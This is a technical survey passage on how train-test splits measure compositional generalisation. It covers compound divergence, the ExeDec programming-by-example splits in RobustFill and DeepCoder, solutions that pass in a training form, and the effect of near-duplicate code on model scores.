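Suppose a dataset contains only two of the list programs, A = "srt, rev" and B = "rev, srt", and each counts as one compound. Both use each of the two atoms once, so atom divergence is zero however they are split between training and test.

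| Training | Test | Compound divergence | With exponents of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B | 0 | 0 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 10% A, 90% B | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 100% A | 10% A, 90% B | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 100% A | 100% B | 1 | 1 |

In the second row the proportions are reversed, but the divergence is small because training contains both compounds. Removing the last few examples of B from training raises the divergence to 0.87. Keysers and colleagues chose unequal exponents to produce this effect, because they care more about whether training contains a compound than about how often it appears. Since small compounds in real data sit inside larger ones, the researchers also give less weight to a compound that nearly always appears inside the same larger one.

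Keysers and colleagues' algorithm builds the training and test sets one example at a time, occasionally removing one, to approach a target compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Splits that aim for the highest compound divergence are called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. On CFQ they reach about 0.7, the most the researchers could achieve. A split by query pattern on the same data has a compound divergence of only 0.008. CFQ has nearly 35,000 patterns, so holding out some of them hardly changes the mix of smaller pieces.

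Three networks trained from scratch scored above 97% on a random split of CFQ but averaged only 15% to 19% on the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. Across splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variance in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%.

Splits with equal divergence can still differ in difficulty. The three MCD splits of CFQ all have a divergence of about 0.7, but the networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first, so they must have averaged roughly 10% on the other two. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) reports a similar discrepancy for a system that analyses sentence grammar. Neither the divergence at each level of complexity nor the share of unseen constructions explained the discrepancy, and the paper attributes it to idiosyncratic interactions between split and model.

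This method needs a record of the rules that generated each example, and questions written by people have no such record. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) therefore identifies atoms and compounds from the target program alone. In GeoQuery's functional notation, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. The paper's target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) splits also require every atom to appear at least once in training. The table gives the results for T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters.

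| Dataset | Split | Compound divergence | Test examples with an unseen atom (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | Random | 0.03 | 1.4 | 91.1 |
| GeoQuery | Template | 0.07 | 0.9 | 87.0 |
| GeoQuery | TMCD | 0.19 | 0 | 54.3 |
| Spider | Random | 0.03 | 6.2 | 82.0 |
| Spider | Template | 0.08 | 30.3 | 59.2 |
| Spider | TMCD | 0.18 | 0 | 60.9 |

The TMCD split is much harder than the template split on GeoQuery but about equally hard on Spider, although its divergence on Spider is more than twice as high. Unseen atoms do not explain the similar difficulty on Spider. T5-Base scored 53.9% on the template-split examples that contained an unseen atom and 61.6% on the rest, so removing those examples would raise its overall score by only about two points.

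Rare atoms matter more in GeoQuery's TMCD split, where 53% of the model's errors were on programs containing an atom it had seen in only one training example. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* therefore required each atom to appear in at least two training examples. T5 then averaged 69.2% on three new TMCD splits, although other details of the splits had also changed. Some errors that had looked like failures to combine familiar atoms probably occurred because the model had not learned an atom from a single example.

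Compound divergence predicted accuracy less well than local structures did in Bogin and colleagues' comparison. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.36 on the COVR splits and 0.60 on the Overnight splits. They did not design either set of splits to maximise divergence, so these results are weak evidence of how well MCD splits serve their original purpose.

### Better coverage without a better model

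If unobserved structures make programs hard, a training set that covers more structures should raise the same model's score. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2022) tested this on five datasets in *Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation*. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the most common subtree (up to four nodes) missing from the sample and adds an example containing it, until the sample reaches a fixed size. They trained BART on these samples and on random samples of the same size.

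Diverse samples gave better results than random ones on the template splits of all five datasets and on the random splits of four. On four of the template splits, they did about as well as random samples twice as large. More data alone may help less. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023) augmented GeoQuery's training data up to two hundredfold, and accuracy on the query split rose from 29.7% to 32.6%, a gain smaller than the original score's standard deviation of 5.3 points.

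Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations. Diverse samples contain more of the rare subtrees, and their subtrees are less correlated with one another. If `exists` only ever appears above `find(dog)`, for instance, a model cannot tell whether the two belong together. Across training sets from three of the datasets, accuracy was lower when subtrees were more correlated.

Because the architecture, the test set and the number of examples stayed the same, the gains came from the choice of examples. A low score on a template split may therefore mean that training showed each atom in too few settings, and a second team with a better-chosen sample could report a higher score for the same model. But a model that had learned the general rule for filling a slot would not need to see so many fillings, so depending on coverage is also a limit on composition. If a score is reported without the training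 set's coverage, readers cannot tell how much of a low score is due to poor coverage and how much to the model's limited ability to compose.

Varied examples can also discourage copying without producing correct programs. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (2022) analysed a model's errors on calendar requests. When the prompt contained the most similar examples, 41% of the wrong answers reused an example's template. With one method of choosing diverse examples, only 11% did, but about 80% of the wrong answers still lacked a symbol that the correct program needed.

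### How far benchmarks agree about models

Different splits might still rank models in the same order, even if no split gives the "right" score. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) checked this for 18 splits of four datasets in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*.

| Dataset | Origin | Splits |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Rules | Random, length, template, "jump", "turn left", three MCD |
| COGS, sentences with logical forms | Rules | Random, new constructions |
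| GeoQuery | People | Random, length, template, TMCD |
| Spider | People | Random, length, template, TMCD |

They trained six models on each: two pretrained models, T5 and BART; a Transformer and two recurrent networks (LSTMs) trained from scratch; and Neural-BTG, a system designed for compositional tasks. They repeated each run with three random seeds, or five for the LSTMs.

Sun and colleagues measure agreement between splits, which they call concurrence, with Kendall's τ. Six models form 15 pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that two splits rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by 15. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Because of the random seeds, a split does not agree perfectly with itself, and the average self-agreement was 0.76. They therefore set the threshold for high agreement at 0.7, below the 0.8 used in an earlier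 study of question answering.

Of the 153 pairs of splits, 10 passed. The average was 0.22, which means that two splits ranked a given pair of models in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The scores on the three template splits show what lies behind these numbers (accuracy in percent).

| Model | GeoQuery | Spider | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 91.0 | 39.6 | 34.3 |
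| BART | 77.1 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Transformer | 56.7 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Two-way LSTM | 55.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Neural-BTG | 53.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| One-way LSTM | 46.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

GeoQuery and Spider rank the six models identically by average score. The reported concurrence is only 0.74 because it also reflects differences between runs. BART falls from second place on those datasets to last on SCAN, and Kendall's τ between the SCAN and GeoQuery scores is 0.33. But five of the SCAN scores are 1.1% or lower, so their order means very little, and τ treats a step from 0.2% to 0.3% the same as one from 57% to 77%. The same problem affects apparent agreement, since two of the ten pairs that passed include this SCAN split.

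Sun and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than the splitting rule. Different splits of one dataset had an average concurrence of 0.38, and splits of different datasets by the same rule averaged 0.32. That difference is small and both figures are well below 0.7, so the safer conclusion is that sharing a rule or a dataset does not make two benchmarks interchangeable. Whether the data was human-written or synthetic made a bigger difference. Splits of the two human-written datasets averaged 0.54 with each other, against 0.22 among the synthetic ones and 0.19 between the two kinds. Shaw and colleagues had earlier found that two models swapped rank between datasets split by the same rule. A specialised network called CGPS beat T5-Base on SCAN's length split, 20.3% to 14.4%, but lost on GeoQuery's, 9.3% to 39.1%.

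Some of the disagreement comes from scoring and vocabulary rather than from the splits. T5 scored zero on the random COGS test when spacing differences counted as errors, and 99.7% when Sun and colleagues ignored them. On COGS's new constructions, T5 led with 82.9%, followed by BART with 78.6% and the Transformer with 56.1%. When the researchers replaced certain words with pronounceable nonsense, the Transformer led with 57.6%, followed by T5 with 50.0% and BART with 44.5%. The pretrained models had apparently led because they were familiar with the words, though they may also handle nonsense strings badly for unrelated reasons.

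### Whether the splits test different abilities

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that low agreement between rankings is not a defect, because handling longer programs and handling new pairs of operations may be separate abilities. If so, a model could be good at one and poor at the other, and the rankings should differ.

Sun and colleagues tested this reply by comparing splits that share a rule. Length is the clearest case because all four datasets have a length split, including one the researchers made for COGS. If these splits measured a single ability, they would rank the models alike. Concurrence between pairs of length splits averaged 0.16, and ranged from 0.54 for COGS and GeoQuery to −0.09 for GeoQuery and SCAN.

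Length in SCAN and length in GeoQuery may well test different abilities, since a long SCAN command mostly repeats actions while a long GeoQuery program nests conditions. But if the ability is specific to both the splitting rule and the dataset, "compositional generalisation" is a label for a collection of skills, and a high score on one template split is no evidence about performance on another dataset, which is what most readers care about.

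A better objection to the study is that it ranks models by raw accuracy, which mixes composition with everything else a task requires. Neural-BTG scored 12.3% on SCAN's random split, where it confused left with right, so its low scores on the other SCAN splits are little evidence about composition. Half of the ten pairs that passed match a random split with a compositional one, which suggests that general skill at a task produces much of what agreement there is. Ranking models by relative gap, the share of random-split accuracy they lose, would give different results. On Spider's template split, BART lost 34% and T5 lost 42%, so BART ranks higher on this measure although T5 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly.

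Low agreement on rankings is also compatible with Bogin and colleagues' finding that models fail on the same programs. Their four models had similar accuracy, so small differences could reorder them. BART-Large ranked first of the four on ATIS with 78.9% and third on Schema2QA with 82.0%. A split can determine most of each model's score by what it leaves out of training, while the ranking depends on the rest of the score.

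The six models in the concurrence study date from 2022 or earlier, so its rankings are no guide to current systems. Recent work controls how the splits are built. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) treats a dataset as a grid of independent factors and withholds blocks of combinations, with settings for the size, number and position of the blocks. Pruthi and colleagues vary how many equivalent compositions the training and test sets share, and which positions each operation has occupied in training. Both designs produce splits of graded difficulty, so researchers can measure how quickly a model's accuracy declines as the splits get harder, instead of relying on a single score from one random split.

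## Holding out combinations of operations in small programming languages

Text-to-SQL systems receive a question that describes the query they should write. In programming by example, the system receives only a few inputs and their intended outputs, and must write a program that produces those outputs. From [5, 3, −4] → [9, 16, 25], for instance, it might infer that the program squares each number and sorts the results. Any program that reproduces the outputs counts as correct, whatever its code looks like.

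Researchers can generate such tasks without limit by drawing a random program, running it on random inputs and hiding the program. If they also train the model from scratch, they control which combinations of operations appear in its training data. They cannot do this with a model pretrained on web text. *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) used this control to build five train-test splits in each of two small languages.

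### RobustFill and DeepCoder

RobustFill programs transform strings. Each program is a row of expressions that extract part of the input, modify it or add a fixed character, and the output joins their results together. This one turns "TURING, Alan" into "Alan.Turing":

```
GetFrom(' ') | Const('.') | Compose(ToCase(PROPER), GetToken(WORD, 1))
```

The first expression takes the text after the space, and the second adds a full stop. In the third, `Compose` applies one operation to the result of another to change the capitalisation of the first word.

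DeepCoder programs transform lists of integers. Each line applies one operation, and later lines can use the results of earlier ones. This program squares and sorts:

```
x0 = INPUT
x1 = Map (**2) x0
x2 = Sort x1
```

Operations such as `Map` and `Filter` take a small function from a fixed set, such as `(*2)` or `(>0)`. So does `Scanl1`, which combines the elements from left to right and keeps every intermediate result. `Scanl1 (+)` turns [5, −2, 1] into the running totals [5, 3, 4], and `Scanl1 (max)` gives the largest number so far at each position.

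A program's length is its number of expressions or lines, excluding the lines that read inputs. DeepCoder is the harder language because its final list may look nothing like the intermediate ones. In RobustFill, each expression supplies the next piece of the output string, so the rest of the string shows what is left to write.

### The five splits

Shi and colleagues proposed seven tests of this kind in 2022. For ExeDec they kept five, dropping the two in which all the training programs had the same length. Two of the five divide the operations into groups. In DeepCoder, group A contains `Map` and the operations that take no function, such as `Sort` and `Take`. Group B contains `Filter`, `Count`, `ZipWith` and `Scanl1`. The table gives the DeepCoder rules and an example pair of programs for each split. The programs omit variable names.

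| Split | Training programs | Test programs | Example from training | Example from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer programs | 1 to 4 lines | 5 lines | `Filter (>0)`, `Sort`, `Scanl1 (+)`, `Reverse` | `Filter (>0)`, `Sort`, `Scanl1 (+)`, `Map (/2)`, `Reverse` |
| New mixtures | All lines from one group | Lines from both groups | `Filter (>0)`, `Scanl1 (+)` | `Scanl1 (+)`, `Sort` |
| Reversed order | Group A, then group B | Group B, then group A | `Sort`, `Scanl1 (+)` | `Scanl1 (+)`, `Sort` |
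| New operation | `Scanl1` alone, or longer programs without it | `Scanl1` with other operations | `Scanl1 (+)` | `Scanl1 (+)`, `Sort` |
| Added functionality | `Scanl1` only with `(-)` or `(min)` | `Scanl1` with `(+)`, `(*)` or `(max)` | `Scanl1 (-)`, `Sort` | `Scanl1 (+)`, `Sort` |

The same two-line program can be a test item in four of the splits. Only the training data differs between them, so the program is new for a different reason in each.

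The RobustFill splits follow the same plan. Training programs have up to six expressions, and the longer test programs have seven to ten. One group of operations extracts substrings, and the other modifies the input or adds constants. The new operation is `Compose`, and the added functionality is applying it to an extracted substring, as in the Turing example.

Whether added functionality tests composition depends on what counts as an atom. Training contains `ZipWith (+)` and `Scanl1 (-)`, so a model has seen both `Scanl1` and `(+)`. If `Scanl1` and `(+)` are separate atoms, `Scanl1 (+)` is a new combination of them. If each complete line is an atom, the test contains an atom that is not in training.

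The other splits have a different complication, because their training data contains evidence against the combinations they test. In the new-operation split, a quarter of the training tasks use `Scanl1` on its own and the rest never use it, so a model could reasonably conclude that `Scanl1` doesn't combine with other operations. Shi and colleagues call such regularities spurious patterns. A model that could have combined the operations may therefore score low because it learned a rule that was true of its training data.

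### How ExeDec writes a program

ExeDec uses two Transformers and repeats four steps.

1. The first network reads the examples and predicts the next intermediate result for each one.
2. The second network receives the inputs and those predicted results, and writes one line of code to get from one to the other.
3. ExeDec runs the line.
4. If the result matches the target output in every example, the program is finished. Otherwise ExeDec updates the task and returns to step 1. In RobustFill, it removes the piece it has just produced from the front of the target string. In DeepCoder, it adds the new result to the available variables.

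ExeDec uses predictions to guide the code it writes, but it keeps a line even if the line's result differs from the prediction. It also explores several candidate programs in parallel, usually ten.

One item from the new-mixtures test has three examples. The first has inputs x0 = [5, −2, 1] and x1 = 2 and expected output [3, 5]. ExeDec solved the item in three steps.

| Step | Predicted result | Line written | Actual result |
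|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [5, 3, 4] | `x2 = Scanl1 (+) x0` | [5, 3, 4] |
| 2 | [5, 3] | `x3 = Take x1 x2` | [5, 3] |
| 3 | [3, 5] | `x4 = Sort x3` | [3, 5] |

A plain Transformer, which writes the whole program at once, began with the same line but then used `Filter` and `ZipWith`, which belong to the same group as `Scanl1`, and got [5, 3]. A version of ExeDec that writes one line at a time without predicting results also stayed in group B and failed. When Shi and colleagues supplied the running totals as the input, all three systems solved the task. The two that had failed could evidently take and sort, but using `Scanl1` first made them favour the operations that had accompanied it in training.

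### Scores on the splits

ExeDec beat the plain Transformer on every split in both languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with ten candidates, averaged over the five splits. The relative gap here compares that average with the score on a test drawn from the training distribution.

| System | RobustFill, training distribution | RobustFill, five splits | Relative gap | DeepCoder, training distribution | DeepCoder, five splits | Relative gap |
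|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExeDec | 95.5 | 87.0 | 9 | 61.2 | 23.1 | 62 |
| ExeDec without predicted results | 94.9 | 80.2 | 15 | 64.7 | 18.1 | 72 |
| Plain Transformer | 90.9 | 42.4 | 53 | 53.6 | 5.7 | 89 |

Most of the improvement over the plain Transformer came from writing and running one line at a time. Predicting intermediate results added another 7 points on RobustFill and 5 on DeepCoder.

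On DeepCoder, much of ExeDec's lead also depends on search. With a single candidate, ExeDec solved an average of 8.4% of tasks across the five splits, compared with the Transformer's 4.9%, but on the training distribution it solved 39.1% to the Transformer's 50.7%. Ten candidates raised ExeDec's average on the splits to 23.1% but the Transformer's only to 5.7%. Programming by example suits this search because a system can check each candidate against the given examples.

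Scores differ greatly between splits, which the averages don't show. In *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025) published separate scores for each split, both for ExeDec and for their own system, TIIPS. TIIPS first tries to solve a task without predicted results. If that fails, it tries again with a prediction for the first step only, then for the first two, and so on. In the column without predictions, the second network receives only the final target, although in training it received the correct result for each step. Every system had the same number of attempts, and a program also had to work on an example the system had not seen.

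| Test | RobustFill, ExeDec | DeepCoder, without predictions | DeepCoder, ExeDec | DeepCoder, TIIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 94.8 | 30.4 | 45.2 | 47.5 |
| Longer programs | 91.4 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| New mixtures | 98.1 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 26.0 |
| Reversed order | 96.7 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 26.6 |
| New operation | 87.1 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 24.3 |
| Added functionality | 58.3 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 17.0 |

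On RobustFill, ExeDec did better on new mixtures and reversed order than on the training distribution. The most likely explanation is that the held-out programs were easier, as with the GeoQuery template split on which GPT-4o improved. Differences in difficulty affect every relative gap here, because the splits draw their test tasks from different sets of programs. For example, a five-line program would be harder than a two-line one even for a model trained on both.

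Added functionality was ExeDec's worst split on RobustFill and its second worst on DeepCoder. What is new in these programs lies inside a single line, so dividing the program into lines doesn't remove it. Shi and colleagues gave the second network the correct intermediate result and checked whether its next line behaved correctly. On DeepCoder, the line did so 98.9% of the time in the ordinary test and 60.0% with added functionality.

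On three of the five DeepCoder splits, the second network did better without predicted results than with them. A wrong prediction can make it miss a program it would otherwise have found. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis*, had already made a similar comparison with the original ExeDec models. When they ran the second network repeatedly without predictions, it came close to ExeDec's DeepCoder scores except on longer programs. In most of the DeepCoder tasks that ExeDec solved, its intermediate results and code differed from the reference, and it usually took more steps.

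In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the first network on the reference program's intermediate results but also rewarded it for predictions that made the second network more likely to write the correct line. On DeepCoder's ordinary test, its predictions matched the reference in 32% of steps, compared with 79% for a network trained purely by imitation, but they led the second network to write the correct line more often (87% against 73%).

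The new training raised accuracy on longer DeepCoder programs from 33.3% to 40.7% and on the training distribution from 66.5% to 73.6%, so the relative gap between them shrank only from 50% to 45%. On longer RobustFill programs, where the order of the steps is fixed, both methods scored 90.8%. Both scores for longer DeepCoder programs are far above the 4% and 6% in the table, although the split follows the same rule. The systems differ, and the newly generated tasks were probably easier too.

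### Language models given a few examples

Shi and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, though these results are now dated. Each prompt described the small language and gave four solved tasks from the training side of a split, followed by a new task that needed at most three steps. Each split had 200 test tasks. When the model wrote the whole DeepCoder program at once, it solved 23 tasks that resembled the examples and an average of 2.4 across the five splits. With ExeDec's step-by-step procedure and ordinary Python expressions in place of most DeepCoder operations, it solved 46 tasks that resembled the examples and an average of 8.4 across the splits.

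As with Li and colleagues' bank of SQL examples, the split cannot control what was in the pretraining data, and PaLM 2 must have been trained on many Python programs that filter a list and then sort it. Zenkner and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 experiments by testing language models only on the training distribution. Three models from 2024, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, solved at most 10% of the tasks without further training. Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's score to 28%, and training with the reward described above raised it to 34.5%. These figures do not show what current models can do.

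### A model that learns its own operations

ExeDec learns from the reference programs and their intermediate results. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) introduced the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), which can learn from inputs and outputs alone. The NLI learns its own vocabulary of up to 512 operations. One network predicts a sequence of these operations from the examples, and a second applies them one at a time to produce the output.

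NLI's first guess at the program is often wrong on unfamiliar tasks, so NLI improves it by gradient search. It treats each choice of operation as a set of weights and gradually adjusts them so that the program reproduces the examples better. It then applies the improved program to a new input.

The main composition test uses more than 20 functions on sequences, such as reversing a sequence or adding 2 to every element. Every training task uses one function, while the test tasks combine two or more. The table gives the share of correct outputs.

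| System | Single functions | Compositions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reads the examples | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The same, with further training on each task's examples | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Latent Program Network | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Latent Program Network with gradient search | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| NLI without search | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| NLI with gradient search | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Perfect or near-perfect accuracy on single functions is therefore almost no evidence that a system can combine them. The baselines may also have succeeded on some pairs without composing functions, if one known function can replace the pair.

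NLI needed both its learned language and the search. Without the search, it did no better than the baselines. The Latent Program Network, which represents a program as one block of numbers instead of a sequence of operations, reached only 0.29 even with gradient search. The search was extensive, with 8,192 starting points and 100 steps from each.

In a second test, NLI was trained to shift sequences left by one to five places and tested on shifts of six to ten. It scored 0.99, while no other system exceeded 0.03. NLI had learned one operation that shifted a sequence by one place and another that shifted it by two. To shift a sequence by eight places, it applied the one-place operation four times and the two-place operation twice. When trained on shifts of seven to nine places and tested on shifts of one to three, NLI scored 1.00, so it could also extract smaller operations from larger ones.

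On the five DeepCoder splits, the advantage was less clear. NLI was competitive with ExeDec without access to reference programs. It did better than the Latent Program Network on longer programs and new mixtures, but worse on reversed order and added functionality. The comparison with ExeDec is also only approximate, because the researchers had to generate new training data, with 11.6 million tasks instead of the original 60 million. The scoring differs too. NLI has to predict the output for a new input, whereas ExeDec's original score required a program that fits the given examples.

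### Correct programs in a form from training

As with the Bash pipelines that Shin and colleagues tested, these splits hold out the form of the reference program but score only outputs. A model can therefore pass a test item by writing a program whose form appeared in training.

Shi and colleagues' own case study contains an example, from the new-operation split of RobustFill. The task turns dates like "12.04 1999" into "1999/12/04". ExeDec solved it with `Compose`, the operation that training had shown only by itself:

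```
GetToken(NUMBER, -1) | Const('/') | Compose(Replace('.', '/'), GetFirst(CHAR, 5))
```

The version without predicted results avoided `Compose` and assembled the date from separate pieces:

```
GetToken(NUMBER, -1) | Const('/') | GetUpto(NUMBER) | Const('/') | GetToken(NUMBER, -2)
```

Training included programs of two to six expressions without `Compose`, so this answer has a form that appeared in training. Both answers are correct, and both count as successfully combining a new operation with others. Shi and colleagues did not filter the RobustFill tasks for this problem. They consider it far less common there than in DeepCoder because joining strings leaves fewer ways to reach the same output.

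Shi and colleagues did filter the test tasks for DeepCoder. They listed every program up to a maximum length, in both the training and the test form, and found the shortest programs that solve each task. A task could enter the test only if all of its shortest solutions had the test form. This excludes any task that has a training-form solution as short as the reference, including tasks whose multi-step reference program one familiar operation can replace. It doesn't exclude tasks with longer training-form solutions, which they acknowledge are extremely difficult to detect in general.

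Such solutions are easy to construct for the added-functionality split. Training never uses `Scanl1` with `(max)`, but it does use it with `(min)`, and the largest of several numbers is the negative of the smallest of their negatives. This program therefore gives the same result as `Scanl1 (max)` on every list:

```
x1 = Map (*(-1)) x0
x2 = Scanl1 (min) x1
x3 = Map (*(-1)) x2
```

The three-line program turns [2, 5, 3] into [−2, −5, −3], then [−2, −5, −5], then [2, 5, 5]. Training includes programs of this length. The filter keeps the task because the one-line solution is shorter, so a model that finds the three-line version gets full marks for functionality it never used. The model may still have combined operations in a new way, since these three lines may not have appeared together in training, but it has not extended `Scanl1` to a new function.

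Longer programs should be the safest split, because any solution of a training length would be shorter than the five-line reference. Zenkner and colleagues used the same kind of filter in 2026 and concluded that no test task could have such a solution. Yet one of their examples has a five-line reference and the following four-line solution, written out here from their description:

```
x2 = Map (/2) x1
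x3 = ZipWith (*) x0 x2
x4 = Map (*(-1)) x3
x5 = ZipWith (max) x1 x4
```

For x0 = [3, 7, 1, 4] and x1 = [−3, −1], the lines give [−2, −1], [−6, −7], [6, 7] and [6, 7], and the last list is the required output. Only the test of longer programs has five-line references, so the filter apparently missed this case.

### Programs that only fit the examples

The three-line program above works on every list, but a program may also match the examples by luck. In one DeepCoder task, the reference program is `Scanl1 (max)` and all three examples use lists of two numbers, such as [42, −48] → [42, 42]. ExeDec sorted the list and then took the larger number at each position of the sorted and original lists. That works for every list of two numbers but can fail on longer ones, such as [3, 1, 2], where it returns [3, 2, 3] instead of [3, 3, 3].

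In a similar task, ExeDec needed six lines. Four of them cancel out, because max(x, min(x, y)) is always x. The other two do the same sorting and comparing.

Testing each program on an extra example catches some of these accidental solutions. ExeDec's average on the five DeepCoder splits was 23.1% in the original experiment and 11.8% in the TIIPS comparison, which used an extra example. Its average on RobustFill hardly changed, from 87.0% to 86.3%. This fits with accidental solutions being common in DeepCoder and rare in RobustFill, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of attempts, so the extra example may not explain the whole drop. An extra example also cannot catch a program that is correct on every input, like the one that replaces `(max)` with `(min)`.

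### Whether anyone has counted

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Zenkner and colleagues report how many of the solved test items have a solution in a training form. The nearest evidence compares solutions with the reference program. Zenkner and colleagues examined more than 8,900 DeepCoder tasks that ExeDec had solved, and most of the solutions differed from the reference. In 2026, they looked at the tasks that their new system solved but that the same second network failed when given the reference's intermediate results. Of the DeepCoder solutions to these tasks, fewer than 2% matched the reference, 24% were shorter and 28% were longer. But a program can differ from the reference and still have the held-out form, so these figures don't show how many solutions have a training form.

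The missing count would be easy to produce for systems that write programs. Determining whether a task has any training-form solution requires a search over programs, but checking the form of the program the system wrote does not. For DeepCoder, the check is whether the answer contains `Scanl1` in the new-operation split, and whether its operations come from both groups in the new-mixtures split. NLI can't be checked this way because it writes programs in its own operations, one of which could replace several DeepCoder lines.

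The count could also change the comparison between systems. ExeDec tends to write longer programs than the reference on DeepCoder and gains much more from extra candidates than the plain Transformer does, so it has more chances to find a roundabout solution in a familiar form. Such solutions may account for some of its fourfold lead on the DeepCoder splits. Until someone sorts the solved tasks by the form of the answer, each system's score is an upper limit on how often it wrote the kind of program the split held out.

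## Near-duplicate code on both sides of a split

A generator produces the programs in DeepCoder and RobustFill, so researchers know which forms they have held out. People write most real code, and they create duplicates when they fork whole projects, paste library files into their own, start from the same boilerplate or publish files that a tool generated. The 51.76 billion files downloaded from GitHub in 2021 and 2022 for *the stack dedup*, a collection of public code, included only 5.28 billion unique files.

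Deleting exact copies leaves near-duplicates, which differ only in small details such as names, comments or a few lines. *The Stack* (2022) reports that removing these shrank the permissively licensed part of the collection from 3.1 to 1.4 terabytes.

File versions are another growing source of near-duplicates, because newer training sets include each project's history as well as its latest state. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured 306 public repositories and found that the history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. For 25 mature projects, the figure was 89. Each edit changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the file unchanged, so exact matching removes none of these copies.

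Grouping files by exact text therefore does almost nothing to keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. The median source file in Chopra's sample has seven versions, and an exact-text key puts each version in its own group, so when one version is in the test set, another is almost always in training.

### What duplicates do to a score

*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) separates duplicates by where they occur. Duplicates within the training set give some files too much weight in training. Duplicates within the test set cause the same answer to be counted several times, which can raise or lower the score. Cross-set duplicates, with one copy in the training set and another in the test set, usually raise the score because the model can repeat what it has already seen.

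Suppose a dataset D contains |X| distinct files, and file x<sub>i</sub> occurs c<sub>i</sub> times. If f(x<sub>i</sub>) is the model's score on that file, the ordinary average over the dataset is

$$\hat f = (1-d)\,\bar f + d\,\beta, \qquad d = \frac{|D|-|X|}{|D|}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_i (c_i-1)\,f(x_i)}{|D|-|X|}$$

Here f̄ is the average with each distinct file counted once, d is the share of the dataset made up of surplus copies, and β is the average score on those copies.

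Suppose a test set has ten files, and five of them are copies of one configuration file. The model gets the configuration file and two of the other five files right.

- The reported accuracy is 7 out of 10, or 0.7.
- Counting each distinct file once gives f̄ = 3/6 = 0.5.
- There are four surplus copies, so d = 0.4. The model gets all of them right, so β = 1.
- The formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, as it should.

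Even 0.5 may be too high. If the training set also contained a copy of the configuration file, the file is a cross-set duplicate, and leaving it out gives 2 out of 5, or 0.4.

As an alternative to deleting copies, Allamanis suggests weighting each file by 1/c<sub>i</sub>, where c<sub>i</sub> is the number of copies of file i, so that five copies together count as one file. This keeps small variations that may help a model learn, but it doesn't correct for duplicates shared between the training and test sets if the weights are computed separately within each set.

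### Finding near-duplicates

Allamanis adapted an existing clone detector, SourcererCC, to compare whole files. It works in four steps.

1. Extract every identifier and literal from each file, ignoring keywords, operators and punctuation.
2. Make a set of the distinct tokens, and a second list that also records how often each one occurs.
3. For each pair of files, compute the Jaccard similarity of both. This is the number of tokens the files share divided by the number that occur in either.
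4. Treat the files as duplicates if the similarity exceeds 0.8 for the sets and 0.7 for the lists with counts. If A matches B and B matches C, put all three in one group.

For example, if two files each have 20 distinct names and literals and differ in two of them, they share 18 of the 22 found in either file. Their similarity is 18/22, or 0.82, which passes the first threshold. If they differ in three, the similarity is 17/23, or 0.74, and the detector treats them as separate files.

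*CodeNet* (2021) uses the same method with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8, which would allow only one of the 20 tokens to differ. Allamanis inspected 200 of the pairs the detector had flagged, and all were real duplicates. This shows that the detector raises few false alarms, but not how many duplicates it misses.

Allamanis ran the detector on ten datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the expected result of randomly assigning 60% of the files to training and 40% to the test set.

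| Dataset | Surplus copies (%) | Test files with a near-duplicate in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concode (Java methods) | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| Python docstrings v2 | 31.5 | 37.4 |
| JavaScript-150k | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Java-Large | 20.2 | 24.1 |
| Python-150k | 6.6 | 8.0 |

The two datasets at the top contain single functions rather than whole files, and small pieces of code match more easily. In JavaScript-150k, most near-duplicates were versions of the same file or configuration files with different values.

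### How much accuracy depended on duplicates

To measure the effect of duplicates, Allamanis trained models on data that still contained them, then scored each model on test sets with and without duplicates of training code. The models are now only of historical interest. The table shows F1 for method naming, tested on Java-Large, and percent accuracy for the other tasks, tested on JavaScript-150k.

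| Task | Model | With cross-set duplicates | Without | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Small neural network | 55.1 | 49.1 | 11 |
| Next token, identifiers only | Small neural network | 17.7 | 8.6 | 51 |
| Variable names | JsNice | 55.0 | 34.4 | 37 |
| Identifiers in code completion | PHOG | 61.4 | 48.9 | 20 |
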